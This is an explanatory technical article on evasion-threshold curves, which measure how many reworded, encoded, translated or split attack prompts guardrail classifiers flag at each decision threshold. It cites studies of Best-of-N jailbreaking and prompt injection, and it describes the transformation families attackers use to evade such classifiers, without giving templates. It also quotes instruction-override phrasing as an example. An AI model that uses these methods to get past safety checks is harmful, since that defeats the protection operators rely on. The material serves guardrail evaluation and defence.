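# Evasion-threshold curves for guardrail classifiers: how many transformed attacks are flagged at each decision threshold

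## Guardrail classifiers, scores and decision thresholds

A guardrail classifier is a model that scores the inputs or outputs of a large language model so that the surrounding application can block harmful or manipulative ones. It gives each text a numerical score and flags the text if the score reaches a chosen value, called the decision threshold. An evasion-threshold curve plots how many transformed attacks the classifier flags at each threshold. Evaluators create transformed attacks by changing the form of existing ones, for instance by rewording or re-encoding them, while trying to preserve their intent. They use the curves to choose a threshold and to see how much a detection figure depends on the threshold used.

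A guardrail is separate from the safety training that leads a language model to refuse many requests. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against attacks on language models, describes a guardrail as an external mechanism that monitors and controls the model's inputs and outputs without altering the model's weights. An evaluator can therefore measure the classifier's errors without running the language model.

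### Where the classifier sits

Some guardrails check the user's prompt before it reaches the language model, so a blocked prompt requires no further computation. Others check the finished answer before the user sees it. Wang and colleagues add a third group, which checks the model's internal features while it is running.

Commercial services often check both prompts and responses. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service that inspects the prompt, passes it to the language model, and then inspects the response. Google Cloud advises customers to keep separate settings for prompts and responses because the risks differ. Developers who follow this advice have at least two thresholds to choose, and a curve for one gives no information about the other.

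Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system. The first classifier uses little compute and screens all traffic, working from the language model's internal activations. It sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which judges the request and the answer together. An answer in agreed code words can look harmless without the request. Since a first-stage flag only sends the exchange to the second classifier, Anthropic can accept more false alarms at that stage than it could if every flag meant a refusal.

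A single classifier in front of the language model is the easiest arrangement to measure. Shire and Kim (2026) assume this arrangement in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors. The detector receives one piece of text, keeps no memory of earlier requests, and either blocks the text or forwards it unchanged. They also note that its false alarms are harmful because blocked text never reaches the model, whereas a user can sometimes get past a language model's mistaken refusal by rephrasing the question.

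### What different classifiers look for

Developers train guardrail classifiers on different kinds of hostile text, and the names for these kinds vary. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* is a small classifier that anyone can download under Meta's licence. Its model card defines prompt injection as manipulating untrusted data in a language model's context window (the text the model is working from) so that the model carries out unintended instructions. For example, a web page might contain an instruction addressed to the assistant that is summarising it. The card defines a jailbreak as a malicious instruction designed to override the safety features built into the model.

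In a plainly harmful request, the user asks without any trick for something the language model should not provide. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free classifier for harmful text and images, gives "how to shoplift" as an example for its category of illicit content.

These definitions overlap in practice because many jailbreaks contain a harmful request, but the classifiers differ considerably in purpose. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to label a prompt malicious if the prompt explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, and Meta states that the label does not depend on whether the prompt is harmful or likely to succeed. Its scope therefore includes a harmless prompt that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and answer only in rhyme, but not a blunt request for help with a burglary. OpenAI's moderation model does nearly the reverse. Its categories cover harassment, hate,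 illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but not attempts to override instructions. Model Armor has one filter for prompt injection and jailbreaks and a separate set for harmful content, and an operator sets their thresholds separately.

The boundaries also change between versions of one product. The first Prompt Guard had an "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally. Meta dropped the label from the second version because the objective had proved too broad to be useful.

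Microsoft's Prompt Shields distinguish attacks by who is attacking: in "user prompt attacks", the user tries to get round the system's rules, and in "document attacks", a third party hides instructions in a document such as an e-mail or web page. Microsoft used to call the first shield "Jailbreak risk detection" and now describes its target as user prompt injection, but the field in the software's response is still called "jailbreak". Anyone comparing two products therefore has to go by the definitions rather than the labels.

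If an evaluator feeds plainly harmful requests to a classifier that Meta built to catch override attempts, a low detection rate is evidence that the test doesn't suit the classifier, not that rewording or encoding has defeated it. The attacks in a test set need to be ones the classifier is supposed to flag in their original form, or the curve has no sensible starting point.

### Score, threshold and flag

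scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the documentation of a machine-learning library, splits classification into a statistical problem and a decision problem. Estimating the chance of rain tomorrow belongs to the first and deciding whether to take an umbrella to the second. The classifier's score corresponds to the forecast. The threshold is a policy about umbrellas, and an operator can change it without retraining the classifier.

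Scores commonly run from 0 to 1. In an example on Meta's developer page *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* explains the score as the probability that the classifier assigns to the "malicious" label, so a higher score means a higher risk. OpenAI's model returns a separate score for each category of harm. In OpenAI's sample output for a frame from a war film, "violence" scores about 0.86 and counts as violated, while "graphic violence" scores about 0.38 and does not.

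A classifier's score can be read as the probability that a text is an attack only if its scores match observed frequencies on the traffic in question, which needs to be checked. If they do match, four in five texts that score 0.8 are attacks. Different classifiers also don't share a scale, so a threshold of 0.8 can be strict for one and lax for another.

A classifier with threshold τ flags an input when its score is at or above τ. Lowering τ can only add flags, on both attacks and benign inputs. Google Cloud offers this choice as named confidence levels. "High" flags only near-certain violations, while "Low and above" flags anything with even a slight indication of one, with a high risk of false positives. The names can mislead because "High" flags the fewest inputs.

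A flagged attack can still succeed, because the response to a flag depends on the application. Model Armor can be set to only log violations or to block them as well, and Microsoft lets customers choose between annotating and blocking. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

Two practical details need settling before anyone can plot a curve, and both concern what counts as the score of an input.

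- Some classifiers produce several scores for one input. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each of them. A moderation model with a dozen categories has a dozen scores. The evaluator has to fix a rule for reducing these to one number. Taking the highest segment score fits Meta's aim of finding a violation anywhere in the text; with categories, one can take the highest or follow a single category throughout.
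- Some products return no score. The response that Microsoft documents for Prompt Shields contains only true or false, which yields a single point and no curve. The named levels of Model Armor yield three points at most. Shire and Kim left Prompt Guard 2 out of their score-based comparisons on the ground that it exposes no continuous score suitable for the purpose, although Meta's own example prints one. Whether a score is available can depend on how one runs the model.

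### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Every test input is either an attack or benign, and the classifier either flags it or lets it pass.

| | Flagged (score at or above τ) | Not flagged (score below τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | true positive: a detected attack | false negative: an attack that evades the classifier |
| Benign input | false positive: a false alarm | true negative: ordinary traffic passes |

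Three rates follow from the counts in these cells.

- Detection rate = flagged attacks ÷ all attacks. Papers also call it recall or the true-positive rate (TPR).
- Evasion rate = attacks not flagged ÷ all attacks, which equals 1 − detection rate.
- False-positive rate (FPR) = flagged benign inputs ÷ all benign inputs.

The detection and evasion rates are computed only from the attacks in the test, and the false-positive rate only from the benign inputs, so doubling the number of benign inputs does not change the detection rate. Precision, the share of all flags that fall on real attacks, does depend on the mix of attacks and benign inputs, unlike the detection rate. All three rates change with the threshold τ. A detection rate and a false-positive rate can be paired only if they come from the same threshold, and such a pair is called an operating point.

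Evasion in this sense describes only the classifier's decision. Wang and colleagues call the same quantity the Pass Guardrail Rate and distinguish it from the attack success rate, which also requires the language model to produce harmful content. The model may still refuse an attack that passes the guardrail. Shire and Kim likewise count an attack as successful once the detector forwards it, and exclude what happens downstream because that depends on the language model and the application.

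### What a single threshold leaves open

Evaluators often report a detection rate at a single threshold, often 0.5. This is a natural choice for a classifier with two labels because it is the point at which the model assigns equal probability to "attack" and "benign". It is also a common software default. scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function* describes 0.5 as the default probability threshold and cautions that it may not be the best value for the task. Shire and Kim ran the outside detectors in their benchmark at 0.5 to reproduce what a practitioner would get by deploying them without changes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares production guardrails at 0.5 and 0.9.

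An invented example, much too small for a real test, shows what such a figure leaves out. Suppose a classifier gives ten attack prompts the scores 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.31. At a threshold of τ = 0.5 it flags nine of them, and its developer reports a detection rate of 90%. An evaluator then rewords or re-encodes the ten prompts without changing what they ask for, and the classifier scores them 0.96, 0.88, 0.62, 0.47, 0.44, 0.36, 0.22, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02. The evaluator also runs the classifier on twenty benign prompts.

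| Threshold τ | Original attacks flagged (of 10) | Transformed attacks flagged (of 10) | Benign inputs flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The reported 90% detection rate is correct, but it applies only to the original wording at one threshold. An operator who sets the threshold to 0.9 to reduce false alarms detects 60% of the same prompts. At the default threshold, the classifier detects 30% of the transformed attacks, which no one could have predicted from the original figure.

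The 30% detection rate at a threshold of 0.5 does not show whether a lower threshold would catch the missed attacks. Here, lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch three of the seven missed attacks and add one false alarm among the twenty benign prompts. Lowering it further to 0.1 would catch only one more attack and add three more false alarms. If all seven had instead scored 0.02, the detection rate at 0.5 would still be 30%, but no threshold above 0.02 would catch any of them, and the operator would need a different classifier or extra processing of the input.

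An evasion-threshold curve extends the transformed-attack column of this table from four thresholds to every threshold. It shows how many of a given set of transformed attacks a given classifier flags, and how many it misses, at each value of τ. The benign column needs to be shown alongside it, because a threshold of zero flags every attack but also every benign input.

"Evasion-threshold curve" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Papers mostly use the term "threshold sweep", which covers more than one kind of plot. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which presents a fast prompt classifier, includes an evasion-threshold curve. It plots the detection rate against the threshold for attacks that break a harmful request into less conspicuous parts. Shire and Kim also sweep all thresholds from 0 to 1, but they track F1, which combines precision and recall, and false-positive rates on difficult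 benign prompts. They test obfuscated attacks separately, at fixed thresholds. A paper that mentions a sweep may therefore contain no curve for transformed attacks, so one has to check which inputs the evaluators scored and which rate they plotted. The more familiar ROC curve uses the same scores but plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate, so neither axis shows the threshold.

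## Building the set of transformed attack inputs

An evasion-threshold curve describes one set of transformed attacks, so it depends on how the evaluator builds that set. The evaluator chooses seed prompts, transforms them, discards variants that are no longer attacks, and records which seed each remaining variant came from. A mistake at any of these steps tends to shift the whole curve up or down, and adding more inputs of the same kind doesn't correct it.

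### Choosing the seed prompts

Evaluators usually take seed prompts, the attacks in their original form, from public collections. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a study of how rephrasing affects the safe behaviour of language models, uses two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. After duplicates were removed, the set had 370 seeds: 100 each on physical harm, cyber-abuse and fraud, and 70 on violent wrongdoing. Each seed appears in its original form and in four reformulations, for a total of 1,850 prompts. This gives every seed equal weight and allows each reformulation to be compared with its original.

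Seeds like these suit a classifier for harmful content but not a detector of override attempts. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes Meta's in-house test set for Prompt Guard, which consists of jailbreak techniques instead.

Keeping only the seeds that the classifier flagged in their original form removes the attacks that are hardest for it to detect, so the curve usually overstates detection for the whole collection. Evaluators might filter this way to avoid blaming a transformation for a miss that would have happened anyway, but the filter also makes the choice of seeds depend on a threshold. The invented classifier of the previous section flagged nine of its ten seeds at 0.5 but only six at 0.9, so filtering at these two thresholds would produce curves for different sets of attacks. Filtering also gives each classifier its own set of seeds, which makes comparisons between classifiers less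 reliable. If a classifier's scores vary from run to run, the filter admits some seeds that crossed the threshold by luck and may fall below it again without any transformation.

It is safer to choose seeds that fall within the classifier's stated scope, including those it missed before transformation. The evaluator can still report separately how many of the originally flagged seeds go unflagged after transformation.

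### Transformation families

A transformation family is a class of changes of one kind. The families below are common, although papers divide them differently.

| Family | What changes | How the result can stop being an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Character changes | Spelling, case or symbols within words | The language model can't read the text |
| Encoding | The whole request, by a reversible code | The language model can't decode it |
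| Paraphrase | Wording and sentence structure | The rewrite softens or drops the harmful part |
| Translation | The language | The translation is wrong, or the model knows the language poorly |
| Wrapping | The text around the request, such as a role or a scenario | The new setting changes what the request is for |
| Optimised additions | An algorithm adds text tuned against a language model | The addition has no effect on other models |
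| Splitting | One request becomes several parts or turns | The parts no longer add up to the request |

Wang and colleagues instead group attacks partly by how attackers produce them, as manual, optimisation-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn, so the same text can belong to differently named groups in two papers. A text can also combine several changes. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, assigns each transformed prompt to the method responsible for its main change. It describes its attack families by mechanism, which is enough to interpret the results, and leaves out reusable templates.

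A language model with safety training may refuse to rewrite a harmful request, or may distort it. The study with 370 seeds therefore used reformulations prepared in advance as fixed texts and, where possible, produced them with methods that have no safety filter, such as machine translation. Only the indirect framing required a language model. Because the texts are fixed, every system in a comparison receives the same input.

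Many families of transformations can be applied at different strengths. A character change can affect one word in twenty or every second word, and a paraphrase can replace one phrase or rewrite the whole text. Stronger changes often lower the classifier's score more, but they are also more likely to stop the text from working as an attack. The evaluator needs to set the strength before looking at the scores, since it is otherwise easy to pick whichever setting gives the most striking curve.

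### Checking that the intent survives

If a transformed input no longer asks for anything harmful, a low score is correct and should not count as a miss. *Who Judges the Judges?* requires a transformed query to keep the seed's risky entity, action and target, as well as the direction of the judgement it calls for. This definition is usable, but a person or an automated system has to apply it to each variant.

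*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) converts the original and changed prompts into vectors that represent their meaning, and automatically rejects the change if their cosine similarity is below 0.80. It exempts changes that deliberately swap the social group mentioned in a prompt, since these can lower the similarity while leaving the harmful intent intact. Encodings pose a similar problem, because an encoded request shares hardly any words with the original prompt. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which tests guardrails on paraphrased responses, keeps only the paraphrases that a language model judges to be equivalent.

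*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* removed prompts that WildGuard, a safety classifier, did not label harmful in two of its three subject areas. The filter had little effect there, removing only 13 of 1,849 prompts. But using it to build a test set for WildGuard would remove the harmful prompts that WildGuard misses, which would inflate the measured detection rate of WildGuard and probably of classifiers trained on similar data. The study skipped the filter in the third area, fairness and bias, after WildGuard passed some harmful prompts.

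In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) audited one commercial moderation classifier from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Clarifai. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite comments from Wikipedia and Reddit, and compared the labels before and after. They also checked some of their variants by hand. On the Reddit comments, rewriting changed most "unsafe" labels to "safe" for three of the four classifiers. For the fourth, Google Cloud's, it affected safe and unsafe labels about equally.

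Some of this apparent evasion may be correct classification. In some of the comments that all four classifiers stopped flagging, the rewriting had replaced the offensive words. For example, "like a slob" became "unkempt", and "ignorant" became "uninformed". Achara and Chhabra consider that such rewrites convey the same message. But word choice is a large part of what makes a comment offensive, so a lower score from an insult classifier seems reasonable.

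Achara and Chhabra checked rewrites by hand and found that 19 of 200 harmful comments from the Wikipedia data had become harmless, as had 16 of 100 from Reddit. They conclude that most rewrites stayed harmful, but losses of this size can noticeably change a curve. Suppose that 16 of 100 rewrites are harmless and the classifier flags 50, all of them among the 84 that are still harmful. The evasion rate appears to be 50%, but among the harmful rewrites it is 34 in 84, or about 40%. The correction could differ at other thresholds, so the evaluator has to remove the harmless variants before computing the curve rather than adjust it by a constant afterwards.

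### Checking that the attack works

A variant can keep the intent of the original request and still fail to get a harmful answer from a language model, which matters most for methods that produce variants in bulk. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) studied a guardrail against Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits many randomly altered copies of one request until one succeeds. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and made 5,000 variants of each, 795,000 in all, by changing characters and scrambling words. They gave every variant to LLaMa-3-8B-instruct, a small open model from Meta. An automatic grader classified 26,946 of the variants, about 3.4%, as successful.

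If w is the share of variants that work, the detection rate at any threshold τ is a weighted average:

D_all(τ) = w × D_working(τ) + (1 − w) × D_failed(τ)

With w at 3.4%, failed variants determine almost the whole curve. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the failed variants at some threshold but only 40% of the working ones. The curve for all variants shows a detection rate of about 88%, although most of the working variants get through. If the classifier instead flags 40% of the failed variants and 90% of the working ones, the curve shows about 42%.

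The guardrail of Armstrong and colleagues did not show such a gap. It uses a language model to answer several times whether a prompt is dangerous or an attempted jailbreak. Each "yes" adds 2 to a total, each "no" subtracts 1, and the guardrail blocks the prompt if the total is positive. The researchers tried it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked five times per prompt, and with LLaMa-3-8B-instruct, asked 25 times.

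| Test prompts | Blocked, Claude version | Blocked, LLaMa version |
|---|---|---|
| 159 original requests | 100% | 98.74% |
| 1,000 variants that worked | 99.90% | 99.80% |
| 1,000 variants that failed | 99.50% | 100% |
| 1,590 variants, unfiltered | 99.94% | 99.94% |

Which variants are counted makes little difference here because nearly every prompt was blocked. The Claude version let through five failed variants. Four of them each received one "yes" and four "no", a total of −2, so a lower threshold would have blocked them. The fifth, a three-word request with its letters badly scrambled, received no "yes" and had the lowest possible total, −5, so no threshold could have caught it without blocking every prompt. If it were counted as a miss, the curve would include an attack that the guardrail could never stop, even though the target model had not complied with it.

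Counting only working attacks makes the curve depend on the target model. The 26,946 successes were against LLaMa-3-8B-instruct, and another model would refuse some of those attacks and comply with others that LLaMa refused. The curve therefore measures how well the classifier protects one model, and it can change when the operator replaces that model, even if the classifier stays the same. Counting only working attacks also requires running a language model, which is otherwise unnecessary for testing a classifier. Some attack collections are already filtered this way. One dataset in IBM's benchmark, discussed below, contains optimised additions selected because they worked against Vicuna-13b.

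A transformed attack can fail because the model couldn't read the text, which means the attack was unusable, or because the model understood the request and refused. A refused variant is still valid because it carries the harmful intent and might succeed on another model or on a second attempt, since language models' answers vary. Removing all failed variants would therefore discard many inputs that a classifier ought to flag. An evaluator can draw the main curve from every variant that keeps its intent and, where the target model is known, add a separate curve for the variants that worked, stating which model was used and how success was judged.

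The judging is uncertain. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automatic judges with human majority votes on 596 model answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were not harmful. Three general language models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on ordinary data can become unreliable on the often distorted answers that models give to adversarial prompts.

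These errors matter a lot when few attacks work. If a grader wrongly passed 1% of the 768,054 failures in Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, it would add nearly 7,700 false successes. They graded with LLaMa-3-8B-instruct because it was faster and cheaper than GPT-4o, which the original Best-of-N study used, and they found the results reasonable on inspection. When they ran their own guardrail on the answers from 1,000 supposed successes, it blocked only 760. They suggest that the guardrail may have been more permissive than the grader, but the disagreement shows how much the set of "working" attacks depends on the judge.

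*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that many attacks stopped a model from refusing but also made its answers poor, so a judge that checks only for refusals would overrate their success. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which covers 28 jailbreaks, reports the opposite for the most advanced models. The older finding is a reason to check the quality of answers, but not to assume that attacks that get past a current model are harmless.

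### Separating training and test data

Variants of the same seed should not appear in both the training and the test data. If they do, a classifier can recognise a test request because it was trained on another variant of it, without having learned to handle the transformation.

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers for *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, IBM's benchmark of 15 defences. They used 80% of each training source for training and validation and 20% for testing, and removed duplicates. However, three of the sources draw on the same list of harmful requests. One contains the requests unchanged, and the other two contain versions altered by optimisation algorithms. Removing duplicates doesn't catch these versions because their text differs. If the split was random within each source, roughly nine in ten test requests from this list would have another version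 in the training data. Assigning each original request to training or testing before transforming it avoids this overlap.

Classifiers can also exploit regularities of whole datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset, with a test on a dataset left out of training. For a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC (the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input) fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four underlying models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so recognising one of these is enough to label its prompts correctly. A new dataset also brings new subjects and formats, so the drop does not measure seed overlap alone.

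Evaluators rarely know a commercial classifier's training data, so they usually can't make these separations. One alternative is to write new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports detection rates of 54–91% on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks but only 3–50% on 145 newly written ones. Part of the gap could be due to guardrails being trained on the public prompts. But the new prompts often use business or research settings, which may also make them harder to detect, and the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

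Even when the seeds are new, the classifier may have been trained on the same transformation families. The closest evidence in *When Benchmarks Lie* is about broad categories of attack, not transformation families. Accuracy on plainly harmful requests was 71.1% when training excluded only the dataset under test, but 44.6% when it excluded every dataset of such requests. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, the difference was about one point. The advantage of having trained on similar attacks therefore varies widely and needs to be measured for each family.

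A test on attack families in the classifier's training data estimates performance against known attacks, while a test on other families gives some idea of performance when attackers change their method. The curve needs a label stating which kind of test produced it. When several classifiers are compared, the same family may be in one classifier's training data but new to another. Meta chose datasets outside Prompt Guard's training data for its in-house test, so it gives no results for competitors on that test.

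### Requests, variants and records

Armstrong and colleagues' 795,000 variants come from 159 underlying requests. Before its final filter, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* has 1,849 prompts from 87 seeds, about 21 per seed, and ten of its original 97 seeds have no prompts left. Seeds can also be related to one another. According to Zizzo and colleagues, the list of harmful requests mentioned above began with a small number of handwritten prompts, and a language model generated ten new ones from each.

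If some seed requests have many more variants than others, they dominate the curve. Keeping only successful attacks can cause this even if the evaluator started with equal numbers, because more variants remain for the seeds that the model complies with most readily. The evaluator can prevent this by using the same number of variants per seed, or by computing the detection rate for each seed and averaging those rates. Even then, 5,000 variants of one seed are less informative than 5,000 different requests, because the scores of related variants tend to be correlated.

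None of these corrections is possible without a record for each input. It should contain:

- an identifier for the seed, and the collection the seed came from;
- the transformation family, its strength, and the tool and version that produced the variant;
- the result of the intent check and who or what made it;
- the target model, its answer and the judge's verdict, if the evaluator tested whether the attack worked;
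- the classifier's version and its unrounded scores for the seed and the variant.

Public datasets often record less information. *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) presents JailbreakDB, a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Its five columns give the system prompt, the user prompt, whether the prompt is a jailbreak, its source, and whether it is a raw request or has been rewritten or wrapped. These columns are enough to separate seeds from transformed attacks, but none links a variant to its seed, so a user would have to work out which variants share a seed before splitting the data by seed.

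### Scoring the seeds and keeping families apart

The evaluator should score the untransformed seeds with the same version of the classifier as the variants. Without them, a detection rate of 60% could mean that the transformation defeated a classifier which caught everything before, or that the classifier had caught only 60% to begin with. A transformation can even help the classifier. The LLaMa version of the guardrail in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* passed two of the 159 original requests but only one of 1,590 unfiltered variants. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the odd spelling made the prompts look more suspicious. (Some benign prompts need the same transformations, or a classifier that flags all odd spelling will look like a good detector of attacks.)

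Comparing each seed with its own variants is more informative than comparing two totals. Achara and Chhabra's summary measure is the difference between the share of comments flagged before and after rewriting. If ten comments lose their flag and ten others gain one, the difference is zero, even though twenty labels changed. A record that pairs each seed with its variants shows both kinds of change at every threshold.

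Each family also needs its own curve before the results are pooled, because classifiers differ in which attacks they miss. Zizzo and colleagues report detection rates for two groups of datasets. The grouping mattered for training only with IBM's own classifiers, so the differences for the outside products below reflect the make-up of the test sets.

| Defence | First group (1,844 attacks) | Second group (376 attacks) |
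|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% |
| LangKit injection detection | 40.6% | 65.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 21.7% | 55.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 7.4% |

Llama Guard 2, a classifier for unsafe content, detects a much larger share of attacks than LangKit's detector in the first group but a much smaller share in the second, which contains many role-playing jailbreaks. The ranking of two products can therefore depend on the mixture of attacks. The groups differ in subject as well as form, so the effect of any one transformation can't be isolated from these figures. ProtectAI's pooled detection rate of 27.4% is close to its result on the first group because that group has about five times as many attacks as the second.

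Separate curves for each family may still hide differences between sources, so the evaluator also needs to compare the sources within a family. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a classifier tested on unseen datasets detected 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both belong to the same category. An evaluator who wants a single pooled curve has to choose weights for the families, either equal ones or an estimate of how often each family occurs in the traffic to be protected. Pooling the inputs without choosing weights gives more weight to families with more variants, and those are just the families whose variants were easy to produce.

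## Computing and reading the curve

Once the transformed attacks have been built and recorded, the evaluator runs the classifier on each one and counts how many are flagged at each threshold. Running the classifier takes the most compute, but it only has to be done once per input because an input's score doesn't depend on the threshold.

### From scores to counts

For n transformed attacks, the computation has five steps.

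1. Run the classifier on each attack and store its score, s₁ to sₙ, without rounding.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. For each threshold τ, count the scores at or above it: N(τ) = number of attacks with sᵢ ≥ τ.
4. Divide by the number of attacks to get the detection rate: D(τ) = N(τ) / n.
5. Subtract this from one to get the evasion rate: 1 − D(τ).

Sorting saves recounting, because N(τ) is simply the position in the list of the last score at or above τ.

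Raising the threshold τ can only remove flags, so D never rises. It is a step function that equals 1 up to the lowest attack score, drops by 1/n just above each score (by more where several attacks share one), and equals 0 above the highest. To obtain every value of D, an evaluator needs only the observed scores and one value above the highest as thresholds.

A coarser grid can lose much of the curve's detail. Suppose every attack scores between 0.41 and 0.44, and the evaluator computes D only at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. The plot shows 100% at 0.4 and 0% at 0.5. A straight line between these points passes through 50% at 0.45, where the classifier flags nothing. Drawing the curve as steps at the observed scores avoids this error.

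To count every seed equally, however many variants it has, the procedure needs weights. With m seeds, an attack whose seed has k variants gets the weight 1/(m × k), and D(τ) is the sum of the weights of the flagged attacks. Some guardrails, such as the voting system of Armstrong and colleagues, can give the same text different scores on different runs. For these, averaging the curves from several runs gives the expected detection rate for an attacker who submits each text once. Averaging each text's scores before drawing one curve describes a different guardrail, which runs several times before it decides.

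### A worked example

The invented scores below resemble those in the first section, but here each variant stands under its own seed.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Variant | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

At τ = 0.5, four variants score at or above the threshold, so N(0.5) = 4, D(0.5) = 40% and the evasion rate is 60%. The next table gives the same count at two other thresholds and adds a second measure of evasion.

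| τ | Originals flagged | Variants flagged | Variants missed, of all ten | Variants missed, of seeds flagged originally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 0.5 | 9 | 4 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| 0.9 | 6 | 2 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

(The six originals at 0.9 include seed 6, which scores exactly 0.90. A classifier that flags only scores strictly above the threshold would flag five.)

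The two evasion figures at 0.5 differ because of seed 10, whose original scored 0.32 and so was missed even untransformed. The figure of 6 in 10 is the share of all these transformed attacks that get through. The figure of 5 in 9 measures the transformation's effect, because it counts only attacks whose originals the classifier flagged. The two can differ widely for a weak classifier. If it flags 20 of 100 originals and 10 of their variants, all from seeds it flagged originally, 90% of the variants evade it, but the transformation has removed only half of its detections. Either number could reasonably be called the "evasion rate", so a report needs to state the denominator.

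The second figure can also rise or fall as the threshold increases, because its denominator changes too. In the example it is 4 of 6 (67%) at a threshold of 0.90, 3 of 5 (60%) at 0.91 and 4 of 5 (80%) at 0.92. The evasion rate among all variants never falls as the threshold increases, which makes it the better choice for the main curve.

### Plateaus, drops and shifts

The height of the curve at threshold τ is the share of attacks that score at least τ, so the curve's shape shows how the scores are spread.

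A plateau means that no attack in the set scored within that range. In the example, the variants' detection rate stays at 20% for all thresholds above 0.74 and up to 0.91. Raising the threshold within a plateau leaves detection on this set unchanged and may reduce false alarms, so it makes sense to choose a point near the upper end. The very end is risky because it equals an attack's score, and a similar attack that scored slightly lower would be missed. If a plateau lies well below 100% and extends almost to a threshold of zero, the remaining attacks score so low that no practical threshold will catch them.

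Some plateaus come from the scoring method. When Armstrong and colleagues' guardrail uses five answers, its total score can take only six values: −5, −2, 1, 4, 7 and 10. Its curve therefore has at most six steps, however many attacks the evaluator adds.

Where the curve drops steeply, many attacks have nearly the same score. A small change in the threshold or the classifier then changes the detection rate sharply, so a rate measured near the drop is a poor guide to later detection rates. The drop may come from many near-identical variants of a single seed, so the evaluator should check which seeds are involved before drawing conclusions about a family of attacks.

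A comparison between the curves for originals and variants can show a sideways shift. If a transformation lowers every score by the same amount c, then

D_variants(τ) = D_originals(τ + c)

and the whole curve moves left by c. Lowering the threshold by c restores the original detection rate, at the price of more false alarms. The outcome is quite different if the transformation sends 40% of the attacks almost to zero and leaves the other scores alone. The curve then sinks to at most 60%, except at thresholds close to zero, and the operator can't recover the lost attacks by adjusting the threshold. Most real transformations probably fall between these cases. In the example, the variant of seed 1 lost 0.03 and that of seed 7 lost 0.66, so no single adjustment undoes the change.

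The shape of the curve also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a developer squares every score of the classifier in the example. Squaring preserves the order of the inputs, so the classifier separates attacks from benign text as well as before. But at a threshold of 0.5, it now flags eight originals and three variants, compared with nine and four before. Lowering the threshold to 0.25, the square of 0.5, restores the earlier decisions. Any rescaling that preserves the order stretches or shrinks the curve horizontally but leaves the AUROC unchanged. A curve that stays high over a wider range of thresholds therefore doesn't show that one classifier is better than another.

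For the same reason, the area under this curve makes a poor summary. For scores between 0 and 1 it has a simple meaning:

area under D from 0 to 1 = mean score of the attacks

In the example, the mean score is 0.81 for the originals and 0.42 for the variants. Squaring the scores reduces the variants' mean to 0.29 without changing the ranking. The AUROC is a different quantity from a different plot. The mean score is still useful for checking published curves.

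### Reflex-Guard's sweep

*Reflex-Guard*, published in August 2026, tabulates the detection rates behind its evasion-threshold curve. The guardrail converts a prompt into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and a small classifier uses the vector to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. The guardrail flags prompts whose estimated probability is at least 0.25, the default threshold.

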